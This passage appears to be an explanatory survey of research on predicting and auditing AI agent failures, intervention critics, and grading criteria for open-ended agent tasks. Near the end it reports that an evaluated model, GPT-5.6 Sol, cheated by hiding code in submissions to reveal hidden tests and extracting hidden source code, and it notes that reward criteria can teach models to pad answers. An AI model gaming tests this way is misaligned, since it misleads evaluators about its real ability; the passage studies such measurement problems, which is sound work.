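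In a separate test on 250 tasks, adding Automata's five-turn predictions to this kind of policy reduced the number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2, depending on the budget, but none of these reductions was clearly distinguishable from zero. Using the monitor to stop runs without choosing tasks solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than only choosing tasks.

The researchers then simulated monitors of varying quality to find how accurate one must be. Stopping runs after five turns helped only once the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they had tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55. The threshold is probably so high because a policy that already favors easy tasks leaves fewer failures to stop, while each successful run stopped by mistake is still a loss.

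These thresholds vary by setting. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens. A developer who has to attempt every task once, and cannot use the saved tokens on an easier one, might benefit from a weaker monitor. Real interventions can also do harm that a replay doesn't capture. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a study in which an accurate monitor lowered an agent's success rate by interrupting runs that were going well.

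### The case for useful early signals

Ruan, Huang and colleagues make the strongest claim for early prediction in *Doomed from the Start* (2026). They trained probes on the activations of three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, in a crafting game, TextCraft, and a simulated shop, WebShop. On TextCraft, the probes for two of the models had AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 after one round of interaction. On WebShop, the AUROC of one model's probe rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third.

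The monitor checks the run after each of the first six rounds and stops it if the predicted risk is too high. Each additional check can stop more runs that would have succeeded. If two checks each let 98% of successful runs continue, between 96% and 98% will pass both, depending on whether the checks stop the same runs. Ruan and colleagues therefore set all six thresholds together so that a target share of successful runs would pass every check. The monitor saved between 25% and 60% of the generated tokens with a target of 90%, and between 14% and 45% with a target of 95%, depending on the model and environment.

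The best result saved 60% of tokens and kept 90% of successes. If monitoring is free, the formula from StopLoss gives a cost per success 56% lower than without the monitor. The probes also saved more tokens than a monitor that used only simple behavioural signals. In one WebShop test with the 95% target, the probe saved 42% of tokens and the behavioural monitor saved 10%.

This study did not hold task difficulty fixed either. The researchers split the data by task, so none of the test tasks appeared in the probe's training data. But the activations after one round also reflect the task description, so the probe could have learned that items with long recipes are hard to craft. Each task had four or eight attempts, so the researchers could have compared runs of the same task, but the paper reports only scores pooled across tasks.

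The result of such a comparison is hard to predict. Probes performed near chance on coding runs, which is a reason for doubt, but those runs came from more capable models, and weaker agents seem to fail more predictably. The first round also covers more of a run in these environments, because over a third of the runs finished within two rounds. The monitor saved tokens on the tasks tested, but it is unclear whether it would save any if it had to choose between attempts at the same task.

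This uncertainty matters most for methods that restart an agent after stopping it. In the two-task example, a monitor that detects the hard task will stop nearly every attempt at it, and each new attempt will still have only a 10% chance of success. Restarting makes sense only if the current attempt is less likely to succeed than a new one, which is what a within-task score measures.

FailFast–RestartSmart, a restart method for coding agents, partly addresses this problem. According to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, its training includes pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task, and uses intermediate test results as well as the final outcome. It raises no alarms in the first 20 steps. It reportedly saves 15% to 20% of tokens while wrongly stopping 5% of successful runs. Training on matched pairs encourages the monitor to learn from the run rather than from the task's difficulty,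 but it does not show how much each contributes to the saving. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did not re-test the method, but its late start is consistent with their finding that useful signals take time to appear.

They re-tested EarlyEval, which reports 13% to 26% fewer steps with 89% to 97% accuracy. Its within-task scores stayed near chance through the first five steps. This matters less for estimating an agent's benchmark score in fewer steps, because knowing which tasks the agent usually fails helps with that. But that knowledge gives little reason to stop a particular attempt at a task that someone needs solved.

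In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) predicted failure even earlier, from an agent's first tool call. Their agents answered questions by searching a collection of Wikipedia-like pages. The search tool returned the right pages in some runs, but in others the researchers made it return unrelated paragraphs or plausible but wrong ones. A simple classifier used features such as the overlap in wording between the question, the search and the result. Its AUROC was 0.80 for a Qwen model and 0.85 for a Llama model.

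The deliberate sabotage plays the same role here as task difficulty does elsewhere. The Qwen agent gave exactly the right answer in 33.7% of runs with the correct pages, 6.7% with plausible wrong pages and 2.0% with unrelated paragraphs. If there were equal numbers of each kind of run, a predictor that knew only which kind it was looking at would have an AUROC of about 0.79, almost the same as the classifier's. Without the unrelated paragraphs, it would have about 0.71, compared with the classifier's 0.75. (The paper counts some partly matching answers as successes, so these estimates are approximate.)

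Most of the signal could therefore come from detecting that the tool had returned bad pages. This is useful to detect, since a monitor could respond by searching again. But the tool's response has already introduced the error in such a run, so the classifier is largely detecting an existing error. The study reports no token savings from stopping these runs, and its scores do not show whether the first tool call predicts failure when the tool works normally.

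## Raising an alarm at the step where the error is made

A forecast of failure can be useful even if nobody knows what the agent did wrong, but an online auditor has to find the error. After every step, the auditor reads the prefix and either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that identifies the step at fault. In the rainfall run, a perfect auditor would raise no alarm until step 4, when the agent downloads the 2024 file. A forecaster might reasonably put the risk of failure at 40% after step 3, but an auditor that raised an alarm then would be wrong, because the agent has not made a mistake yet.

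Unlike a check on a proposed action, an auditor reads a step only after the agent has taken it. Downloading the wrong file at step 4 does no harm, but if that step had been a payment, the money would already be gone. *PROACT-Agent* (2026) describes a security guard that likewise can't undo a tool call that has already returned a result, though it reads each update to the agent's context and can stop the run before the next call to the model. In a simulated environment, the guard cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 20.8% to 0.4%. On data from sources not used in training, it identified the exact step at which a run became unsafe in 90.6% of unsafe runs, according to labels from other models.

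### How AgentForesight learns to raise an alarm

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained an auditor called AgentForesight. They collected 1,158 sound runs as well as 1,114 failed ones, because an auditor also has to learn when not to raise an alarm. The tasks cover coding, maths and question answering, and the runs average 11.5 steps. A run counted as sound only if its answer was right, no tool call had failed, and a language model judged that every step served its stated goal.

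About two thirds of the failed runs contain an inserted error. A language model rewrote one step of a sound run, and the researchers kept the result if the run then failed. In one coding run, the program passes all its tests, but the rewritten step has the testing agent report an off-by-one error that doesn't exist. The other failures occurred naturally. For these, five separate GPT-5.4 calls read the finished run and the correct answer and proposed candidates for the decisive error. Three more calls checked each candidate, and at least two had to accept it.

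Training started from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and had two stages. In the first, each failed run supplied two prefixes that differ by one step. For the rainfall run, the correct verdict on steps 1 to 3 is "continue", and the correct verdict on steps 1 to 4 is an alarm that names step 4. The two prefixes are otherwise identical, so the model has to learn what the last step changes. For a correct verdict v\* and a wrong verdict v, the loss is:

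loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(v\*) ÷ π₀(v\*)) − log(π(v) ÷ π₀(v))])

Here π is the probability the model in training gives a verdict, π₀ is the probability the original model gives it, β is a constant set to 0.1, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the wrong verdict to the correct one.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say that this stage gives the auditor a "risk-anticipation prior". But the correct verdict just before the error is "continue", so the training penalises early alarms and teaches the auditor to notice errors rather than predict them.

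The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The auditor earns 1 for correctly raising no alarm and loses 1 for a false alarm or a missed error. If it correctly raises an alarm, part of its reward depends on naming the right agent. The rest depends on how close the step it names is to the right one, a scoring method also used to train AgenTracer.

The untrained model had an exact-step F1 of 21.1. The first stage alone raised it to 35.6, the second alone to 50.4, and both together to 66.4.

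### Where the lead comes from

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the best general-purpose model in the comparison, with an F1 of 46.6. Both auditors read 163 failed runs and 169 sound ones, one step at a time.

| | AgentForesight | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-step F1 | 66.4 | 46.6 |
| Failed runs where it named the right step | 97 of 163 | 88 of 163 |
| Failed runs where it raised any alarm | 125 of 163 | 142 of 163 |
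| Sound runs it interrupted | 4 of 169 (2.4%) | 73 of 169 (43.2%) |

AgentForesight named the right step in only nine more runs, which seems too few to explain a 20-point lead. The published scores fit this formula:

exact-step F1 = 2 × correctly named steps ÷ (failed runs + all alarms)

This gives 2 × 97 ÷ (163 + 129), or 66.4%, for AgentForesight and 2 × 88 ÷ (163 + 215), or 46.6%, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The 142 in the table follows from the second calculation. The definition in the paper's appendix leaves out alarms on sound runs, which would make the scores 67.4% and 57.7%. About half of AgentForesight's lead therefore comes from interrupting fewer sound runs. That is an advantage in a live system, but it isn't evidence that AgentForesight finds many more errors, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised an alarm in more of the failed runs.

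The lead also depends on the task. It is 27 points in maths and 30 in coding, where most or all of the errors were inserted, but only 7 in question answering, where about two thirds occurred naturally. Question answering may be harder to audit, but AgentForesight may also have learned to recognise the style of the inserted errors.

The false alarm rate of 2.4% probably also makes the auditor look better than it is, because the researchers removed every run with a failed tool call from the sound set. Ordinary successful runs are messier, and most of the successful runs that Zhao, Li and colleagues studied contained errors. Three of AgentForesight's four false alarms came in maths runs where a checking agent briefly reported a mismatch and then corrected itself, so messier runs could well cause more false alarms.

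None of the scores measure how quickly the auditor reacts to an error. If the auditor raised an alarm at step 9 of the rainfall run and named step 4 as the error, the alarm would count as exact, although it came five steps late. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also don't test whether acting on an alarm keeps the run from failing.

### The transfer test on Who&When

To see whether the auditor works on unfamiliar systems, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested it on failed runs from Who&When. They report a step accuracy of 57.7%, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. But judging by the percentages, each model's score seems to cover only the runs in which it raised an alarm. The appendix doesn't define step accuracy for this test or give the number of runs. The scores of three of the eight models fit a total of 43, so there were probably at least 43 runs. For each model, the table shows the largest counts, out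 of at most 43 runs, that fit both its step score and its agent score. For GPT-4.1, 8 of 21 would fit too, but the model interrupted 86% of the sound runs in the main test, so it is unlikely to have raised no alarm in half of these failures.

| Auditor | Reported step accuracy | Fits | Share of 43 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight | 57.7% | 15 of 26 | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.1% | 16 of 42 | 37% |
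| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.2% | 16 of 43 | 37% |
| Qwen 7B before training | 36.6% | 15 of 41 | 35% |

If this reading is right, AgentForesight located no more errors than GPT-4.1 or the same Qwen model before training. It raised no alarm in about 17 of the 43 failed runs, and its alarms were more often correct than theirs. With so few runs, even this difference could be due to chance.

An auditor that stays silent when unsure may still be better to deploy, because it interrupts fewer sound runs. Who&When can't measure this benefit, since every run in it failed. The test therefore suggests that AgentForesight also stays silent when unsure on new systems, but gives no evidence that its ability to find errors carries over to them.

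### Why the weak baseline says little about hindsight

One method in the comparison reads the whole run before answering. Its prompt is adapted from AgentDebug, an earlier system for diagnosing finished runs. The method scored an F1 of 9.6, lower than nearly every auditor that saw only prefixes, and it detected no failures in the maths runs. This might suggest that seeing the end of a run doesn't help.

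The baseline is too weak to support that conclusion. It uses the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without training for the task, while AgentForesight starts from the same model and trains on 1,940 runs. The baseline's input also didn't state that a run had failed, although methods for reviewing finished runs normally have this information. The same untrained model did better with prefixes, scoring 21.1, but weak judges commonly do better with prefixes.

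A fairer test would train two copies of the model on the same labels, one with prefixes and one with finished runs, without giving either the run's outcome. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues did not make this comparison. Their procedure also relies on hindsight, since GPT-5.4 needed the finished run and the correct answer to label the natural errors.

### How false alarms add up

An auditor gives a verdict after every step, so a small error rate per step can become a large one per run. If it wrongly raises an alarm at a sound step with probability f, the chance that it interrupts a sound run of n steps is:

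1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| False alarms per step | 12-step run | 50-step run | 100-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 1% | 11% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 46% | 92% | 99% |

A false-alarm rate of 1% per step would interrupt 11% of sound 12-step runs and 63% of sound 100-step runs. To interrupt no more than 5% of the 100-step runs, the auditor could raise only about one false alarm in 2,000 steps. If the sound runs were of average length, AgentForesight's result corresponds to roughly 0.2% per step and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to roughly 5%. The formula assumes that false alarms at different steps are independent. In practice, an auditor that raises one false alarm in a run may well raise another, so the share of interrupted runs would grow more slowly than the table suggests.

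The value of an alarm also depends on how often the agent fails. About half of the runs in the AgentForesight test were failures. If an agent instead failed in 100 of 1,000 runs, and both auditors performed as they did in the test, AgentForesight would raise alarms in 77 failing runs and 21 sound ones, so 79% of its alarms would be justified. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would raise alarms in 87 failing runs and 389 sound ones, so only 18% of its alarms would be justified.

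Checking every step also takes time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed 25.8 seconds per check, which would add about five minutes to a 12-step run, whereas AgentForesight on a dedicated processor would add 12 seconds.

### Checking only the actions that matter

Checking fewer steps can reduce both problems. *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) introduced InferAct, a critic that checks an action only if it is on a list of actions with serious consequences. In a simulated shop, the only action on the list is clicking "Buy Now". In simulated household tasks, the list includes cleaning, heating and cooling objects.

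When the agent proposes such an action, InferAct pauses the run. A language model reads the steps so far and infers what task the agent seems to be doing. It checks whether completing that task would also satisfy the user's request. If it wouldn't, and the action could come midway through a task, the model checks whether the agent is at least on the right track. If that check fails too, InferAct alerts the user, who makes the final decision. In one example, the user wanted blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches, and InferAct detected that the agent was about to buy custom-sized ones.

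In the rainfall run, a critic like this would probably ignore the download, because fetching a file is harmless. It would check the run at step 12, eight steps after the error but just before the agent reports the wrong figure to the user. If the log shows the "2024" header, the inferred task would be to find the rainfall for 2024, which doesn't match the request.

InferAct had the highest macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect actions) in eight of nine combinations of task and model. Its alerts were still often wrong. With GPT-4 Turbo as the critic, the published figures imply that 71% of alerts were justified in the shopping tasks, 64% in question answering and only 44% in the household tasks. In one household task, the agent had correctly heated an apple and put it in the fridge, but GPT-4 Turbo raised an alert because the apple might have needed slicing first.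 The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may do better. Someone also has to list the critical actions in advance, and InferAct doesn't check harmful actions that aren't on the list.

### Simulating the next step

An agent could also try an action in a simulation before taking it for real. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models this option. In four kinds of interactive task, such as pushing boxes to target squares or moving objects with a robot arm, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so the agent could see exactly what an action would do before taking it.

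Most of the models did slightly worse on average when they had the simulator, but the GPT-5 models did not. The models also answered questions about images, for which a video model provided less reliable simulations. Across these questions and the earlier tasks, some models used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and larger GPT models used it less than smaller ones. Models misused about 15% of the predictions they received, and performance fell by up to 5% when simulation was available or required.

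The simulator was perfect in the interactive tasks, so inaccurate predictions can't have caused the poor results there. Qian and colleagues attribute those results to the agents' difficulty in deciding when to simulate, interpreting what the simulation showed and using it in their next decision. The rainfall agent would probably have the same trouble, because a simulated download would show it the same "2024" header that it overlooked in the real table at step 9.

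### Teaching foresight with hindsight

Labels made in hindsight can train a model to judge actions in advance, as long as its input contains nothing from later in the run. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Agent-Editing World Model* to train a critic for web search, command-line work and software engineering. An annotating model read complete successful runs and labelled each action as critical, exploratory or noisy, where "noisy" means it made little progress or went in a wrong direction. The annotating model also wrote a reason for each label, using only what the agent could have known at the time. The critic learned to produce the reason and the label from only the action and the steps before it.

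This arrangement hides later events from the critic but not from the annotator. The researchers filtered out reasons that mentioned later results, but knowing how a run ended may still have influenced which actions the annotator called noisy. Human reviewers have the same problem, known as hindsight bias.

On 3,000 new decisions, the critic's macro-F1 was 70.5%, compared with 59.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The critic's score was lowest for web search, at 60.9%, and highest for software engineering, at 77.8%. Some of its lead probably comes from familiarity with the labelling rules, because the training data and the test used similar annotation. The labels also come from runs that succeeded, so a noisy action is usually a wasted step rather than an error that made the run fail.

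In Self-Retrospection Distillation, Zhang, Chen and colleagues use hindsight to train the agent itself to predict pitfalls. A copy of the model, given the finished run, assigns a probability to each word of the agent's prediction, and training moves the agent's probabilities towards the copy's. The agent doesn't have to write these predictions when it later works on real tasks.

The method is most useful when the agent nearly always fails. A common form of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task and scores each attempt with reward r as:

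advantage = (r − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If every attempt in a group fails, all the rewards equal the average and the agent learns nothing from them. The retrospective copy can still pass on some information about what went wrong. With a 2-billion-parameter model, all attempts failed in 98% of groups. Standard training ended with a success rate of 0%, and adding the predictions raised it to 60.6%. But with one training method, adding them lowered one larger model's success in a simulated shop by 3.6 points.

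### When an accurate warning does harm

An alarm is only useful if the response to it improves the run. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested two responses, using a small critic that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted risk exceeded 60%, the harness either undid the agent's latest action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The researchers tried each response with two versions of the critic, one with its probabilities adjusted to reduce overconfidence. The table shows each agent's success rate without the critic and with the best of these four combinations.

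| Tasks | Qwen3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (HotPotQA) | 57.0% → 54.7% | 70.3% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 38.5% |
| General assistance (GAIA) | 18.9% → 14.5% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 46.7% → 16.7% |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 5.8% → 8.6% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Even the best combination never helped on the first two sets of tasks, and it made MiniMax-M2.1 perform much worse. On HotPotQA, nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to give a correct answer. After a rollback, it often abandoned that answer and began an unnecessary search, which triggered more interventions, up to the limit of three per run. It then often failed to recover, even with plenty of steps left. Replacing the generic warning with an explanation of the suspected problem made MiniMax-M2.1 do even worse, at 24.7%.

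Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with three quantities. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without help, r the share of those failures that interventions turn into successes, and d the share of successes that interventions turn into failures. Then:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Interventions help only if the failure rate p is greater than d ÷ (r + d). In a pilot with Qwen3-8B on 50 household tasks, p was 89%, r was 12% and d was 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, and the formula gives a gain in success rate of about 4.5 points. If an agent with the same r and d failed only half its tasks, interventions would lower its success rate by 22 points.

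The AUROC of 0.94 may overstate how well the critic can tell when to intervene. It comes from 1,372 steps across only 21 tasks, and Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues showed that a score pooled over tasks can mostly reflect how hard each task is. On HotPotQA with Qwen3-8B, the agent's success rate was 51% with the critic and almost as high, 49%, with equally frequent interventions at random steps.

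Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even a critic that intervened only in runs that were going to fail would have raised success on HotPotQA by only 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11 points. Nobody can pick perfectly in practice, but the comparison suggests that these agents benefit more from a second attempt than from an interruption.

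Interventions can work when they give the agent a better action to take. When the critic that Sun and colleagues trained labels an action as noisy, it replaces both the action and the reasoning behind it before the action is carried out. Average scores across six benchmarks were 3.2 to 6.7 points higher than with the strongest alternative, which in some cases was picking the best of three attempts. The gain was largest for the smallest agent, which had 4 billion parameters, perhaps partly because the critic had 35 billion. An agent with 35 billion parameters gained 3.2 points. Replacing the action also worked better than having the agent try again or giving it a hint, which are similar to the two responses Vasudev and colleagues tested.

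Vasudev and colleagues recommend that developers run a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without interventions, before turning interventions on. Such a small pilot can help prevent a collapse like MiniMax-M2.1's, but it is less reliable for an agent that rarely succeeds. Qwen3-8B solved only about five of the 50 household tasks in each round of the pilot, so the estimate that interventions ruin 56% of successes is based on very few runs.

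## Grading open-ended tasks

Locating an error and predicting a failure both depend on knowing which runs failed. For a coding task, a test suite can usually show this. An agent that writes a market report or fills in a spreadsheet may produce work that is partly right, and no single test can establish whether it is good enough. Someone has to write grading criteria and apply them, and poor criteria distort any analysis that relies on the grades.

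### What a developer can settle before the runs

A developer can settle much of the grading scheme before seeing any output, including what the task is, what the agent must leave alone, what the graders will see and how a crash will count. Anthropic's guidance from January 2026 recommends testing the task itself by checking that two experts, working independently, would reach the same verdict on an attempt. It also recommends writing a reference solution that passes every grader, to prove that the task is solvable. A competent agent can fail if the task asks for a script without saying where to save it but the tests check only one folder. When a leading model fails all of many attempts, the task is usually broken.

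It is much harder to list every way an output might be wrong. An agent that copies invoices into a database could misread the due date, the amount or the currency, or confuse the payer's address with the biller's. In *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 1*, Andrew Ng therefore recommends building a quick prototype and reading a few of its outputs before choosing an error measure.

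Reading outputs also exposes faults in the criteria. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a user asks for a "Total" column on one sheet of a workbook and wants the other sheets left unchanged. The work is graded on three criteria: the column exists, the totals are right, and no other sheet has changed. One agent writes formulas, while another pastes the same totals as fixed numbers. Both get full marks, although the pasted totals won't update when the sales figures change. A third agent writes formulas but restyles a heading on another sheet, and the criteria don't make clear whether that counts as a change.

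### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* for graders changing their standards as they grade. They asked nine developers to build automatic checks for GPT-3.5 Turbo's output on a simple task. The model had to extract up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, describe each in a sentence and leave out hashtags. The developers marked outputs as good or bad, and a tool proposed criteria and picked the checks that best matched their marks.

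Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two developers began by marking down any output in which an extracted item wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another developer had to rethink a rule about hashtags because some outputs turned "#Nike" into "Nike". Several developers went back to change earlier grades, but one twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with previous grades.

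Adding a criterion for a failure nobody had imagined makes the grades more informative, so it is easier to defend than relaxing "all" to "most". Relaxing a criterion this way may correct a rule that was too strict, but it may also lower the standard to whatever the model produces.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the developers' criteria would have settled with more time, because the developers were adapting them to the outputs. Their study can't confirm this, since each developer had at most 40 minutes with the tool and most went through the process only once.

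Later studies also found that human standards shift. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), participants rated AI-generated research ideas in two waves, and each participant rated one unchanged control idea both times. The researchers subtracted any change in the control's rating from that participant's second-wave ratings. For example, if a participant's average rating of the AI ideas rose from 5.0 to 5.8 while their rating of the control rose by 0.5, the corrected improvement would be 0.3. This correction is rough because a single control rating can easily move by chance.

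Graders can change their standards and become more familiar with the criteria without clearly becoming more accurate. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who judged chatbot answers over several rounds. In the second round they paid more attention to references, but tended to reward the number of sources instead of checking whether the sources were genuine or relevant.

### Fixed criteria or revised ones?

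The main argument for fixing criteria in advance is that revising them lets a developer choose the result. Suppose two agents are equally good and there are six defensible ways to word a criterion. If each wording is equally likely to favour either agent, independently of the others, the chance that at least one favours the developer's own agent is:

1 − 0.5⁶ ≈ 98%

Real wordings overlap, so the true chance would be lower. But this can happen even when the developer is honest, because the wording that gives the expected result will often seem the most sensible.

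The argument for revising criteria is that those written from the task alone miss real failures. RubricCraft writes criteria, applies them to attempts at the task and repairs any that seem faulty. Hasanbeig and colleagues compared its criteria with ones that a model wrote from the task and the original workbook. Three models each attempted 259 spreadsheet tasks, and the same GPT-5.6 Sol judge applied both sets of criteria. An output counted as wrong if fewer than 80% of the cells it was supposed to change matched the benchmark's reference solution, and as nearly complete if at least 95% matched.

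| | Criteria from the task alone | RubricCraft |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that passed (of 312) | 42.6% | 29.5% |
| Outputs accepted by the benchmark's checker that failed (of 190) | 2.6% | 0% |
| Nearly complete outputs that failed (of 331) | 6.6% | 2.4% |

RubricCraft's advantage came from better instructions for writing criteria and from access to the changes that the reference solution makes to the workbook, which the other method didn't have. Its criteria did about as well before any repairs, so the advantage isn't evidence that revising criteria helps.

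In a separate, more direct test of revision, RubricCraft used the outputs of all three models to repair its criteria, changing 20 sets that it had accepted based on a single attempt. AI reviewers examined 19 of the 20 and judged 11 of the repairs to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. They also concluded that the benchmark's reference solution was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks. A reference solution is worth rechecking when several models' outputs differ from it in the same way.

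In one of the harmful repairs, the revised criteria accepted a mistake that all three models had made, which shows the danger of fitting criteria to outputs. The evidence for revision is also limited because AI agents did the audit and the researchers graded the same outputs that had prompted the repairs.

The two approaches can be combined by revising the criteria on one set of runs and grading a different set.

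### Draft, read, revise, freeze, grade

1. Draft the criteria before running the agent, starting from the request and a reference solution. Decide at the same time how to count cheating, crashes and runs on which graders disagree.

2. Run a sample and read it in full. One developer in the criteria drift study thought that everyone should have to look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria. Attempts from several different models are more useful than repeated attempts by one, because they are likely to fail in different ways.

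3. Revise the criteria and grade the whole sample again. *RubricArmor* (2026) has a sensible rule for accepting a change: the new criteria must catch a confirmed failure, the change must have a basis in the task, and valid answers must still pass. A different verdict alone doesn't show that a change is an improvement.

4. Freeze the criteria, the pass mark, the judge model and its instructions. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates a hidden change in scoring by telling the same judge to choose the lower score whenever it is torn between two. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the agent had got worse.

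5. Grade fresh runs that played no part in the revision. Graders who find a new kind of failure should record it but leave the main score alone. The next version of the criteria can cover it, and earlier runs then need regrading before anyone compares the scores. Including a few old outputs in each new batch helps to detect graders whose standards have moved.

### Three grades for the rainfall run

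Suppose a developer has written four milestones for the rainfall task:

- The agent finds the weather service's data for the right city.
- It obtains the data for 2025.
- It correctly averages the monthly figures in its file.
- It reports one figure in the units that the user asked for.

In this run, the agent downloaded the 2024 file at step 4 and met all of them except the second. Three common grading methods give the run very different scores.

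| Grade | What counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Whether the reported figure is right | 0 |
| Steps before the first error | Steps 1 to 3 out of 12 | 3/12, or 25% |
| Milestones | Three milestones out of four | 3/4, or 75% |

The outcome grade measures whether the user got what they asked for. It should be the main grade for most purposes, since an accurate average of the wrong year's data doesn't help the user. But it can mislead when the test for success is too narrow. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks that involve reproducing research results. According to Anthropic, the graders had marked "96.12" as wrong because they expected "96.124991…", and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After the researchers fixed these problems and gave the model a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

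Narrow tests also penalise good solutions that nobody expected. In one flight-booking task, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the user a better result, and the test marked the run as a failure. Hasanbeig and colleagues found a similar case in which an agent had to replace typed-in numbers in a financial model with formulas. The agent linked one cell to another that held the same value, 0.053. The benchmark's checker failed the whole task because of mismatches in cells that it required to stay the same, starting with this one.

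A correct outcome can also hide faulty work. If the city's average rainfall happened to be the same in 2024 and 2025, the rainfall agent would score 1 by outcome without looking at the right year. Testing it on several cities would soon expose the problem. Repeating a task also helps expose an agent that succeeds by luck. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will pass three in a row only 42% of the time (0.75³).

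The share of steps before the first error can help a developer decide where to look, but it is a poor way to rank agents. If the rainfall agent had spent 20 needless steps reading about the weather before making the same mistake, its score would have risen from 25% (3/12) to 72% (23/32). An agent that made an error at step 2, corrected it at step 3 and reached the right answer at step 12 would score only 8% (1/12). Even successful runs often contain corrected errors like this.

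Milestones measure how much of the work an agent completed. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. The score depends heavily on how the milestones are worded. If the third rainfall milestone were "correctly averages the 2025 figures", the same run would score 2/4, and if the fourth also required the right figure, it would score 1/4.

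Some milestones are also too easy to meet. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an evaluation in which one model submitted work in every attempt but solved the task in only 44% of them. The model would have received full marks on a milestone that only required submitting something.

Milestones can also penalize an agent for taking an unexpected route. Suppose the second milestone were "downloads the 2025 file" and an agent got the 2025 figures by querying the weather service's database. It would score 3/4 for a right answer, the same as the agent that reported the wrong year. For this reason, Anthropic advises against requiring specific tool calls in a set order and prefers to grade what the agent produced. Milestones should describe results ("has the 2025 figures") rather than methods.

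The agent's steps still matter when it could do harm along the way or would probably fail next time. A developer can check for forbidden actions, such as a duplicate payment, separately from the main score. It is best to do this before learning whether the answer was right, to avoid outcome bias. When a model does the grading, Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each quality being graded and allowing each judge to answer "Unknown" if it lacks the evidence.

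### How cheating changes a score

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had to decide how to count cheating when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

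These attempts could pass an automatic test, so the estimate depends on detecting them and deciding what to do with them.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

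Discarding attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. It can also distort the estimate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, cheats in eight, solves one honestly and fails one honestly. Its success rate is 10% if cheating counts as failure and 90% if it counts as success. Discarding the eight attempts gives 50%, based on only two attempts. That figure would be fair if the model cheated at random, but it may well cheat more on tasks it can't solve honestly.

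Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model did the task as instructed. This may understate its ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if no shortcut had been available. Counting cheating as success mixes ability at the task with skill at breaking the test. The 11.3-hour figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

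METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Publishing all three figures was still useful because it shows readers that the choice of rule changes the result by a factor of more than 20.

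Sometimes the error is in the test. Anthropic reports that some tasks in METR's time horizon benchmark asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction therefore scored worse than models that ignored it.

### Grades as training rewards

Grading mistakes matter more when a developer uses the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. If the criteria reward a long list of sources, the model may learn to add sources whether or not they are relevant.

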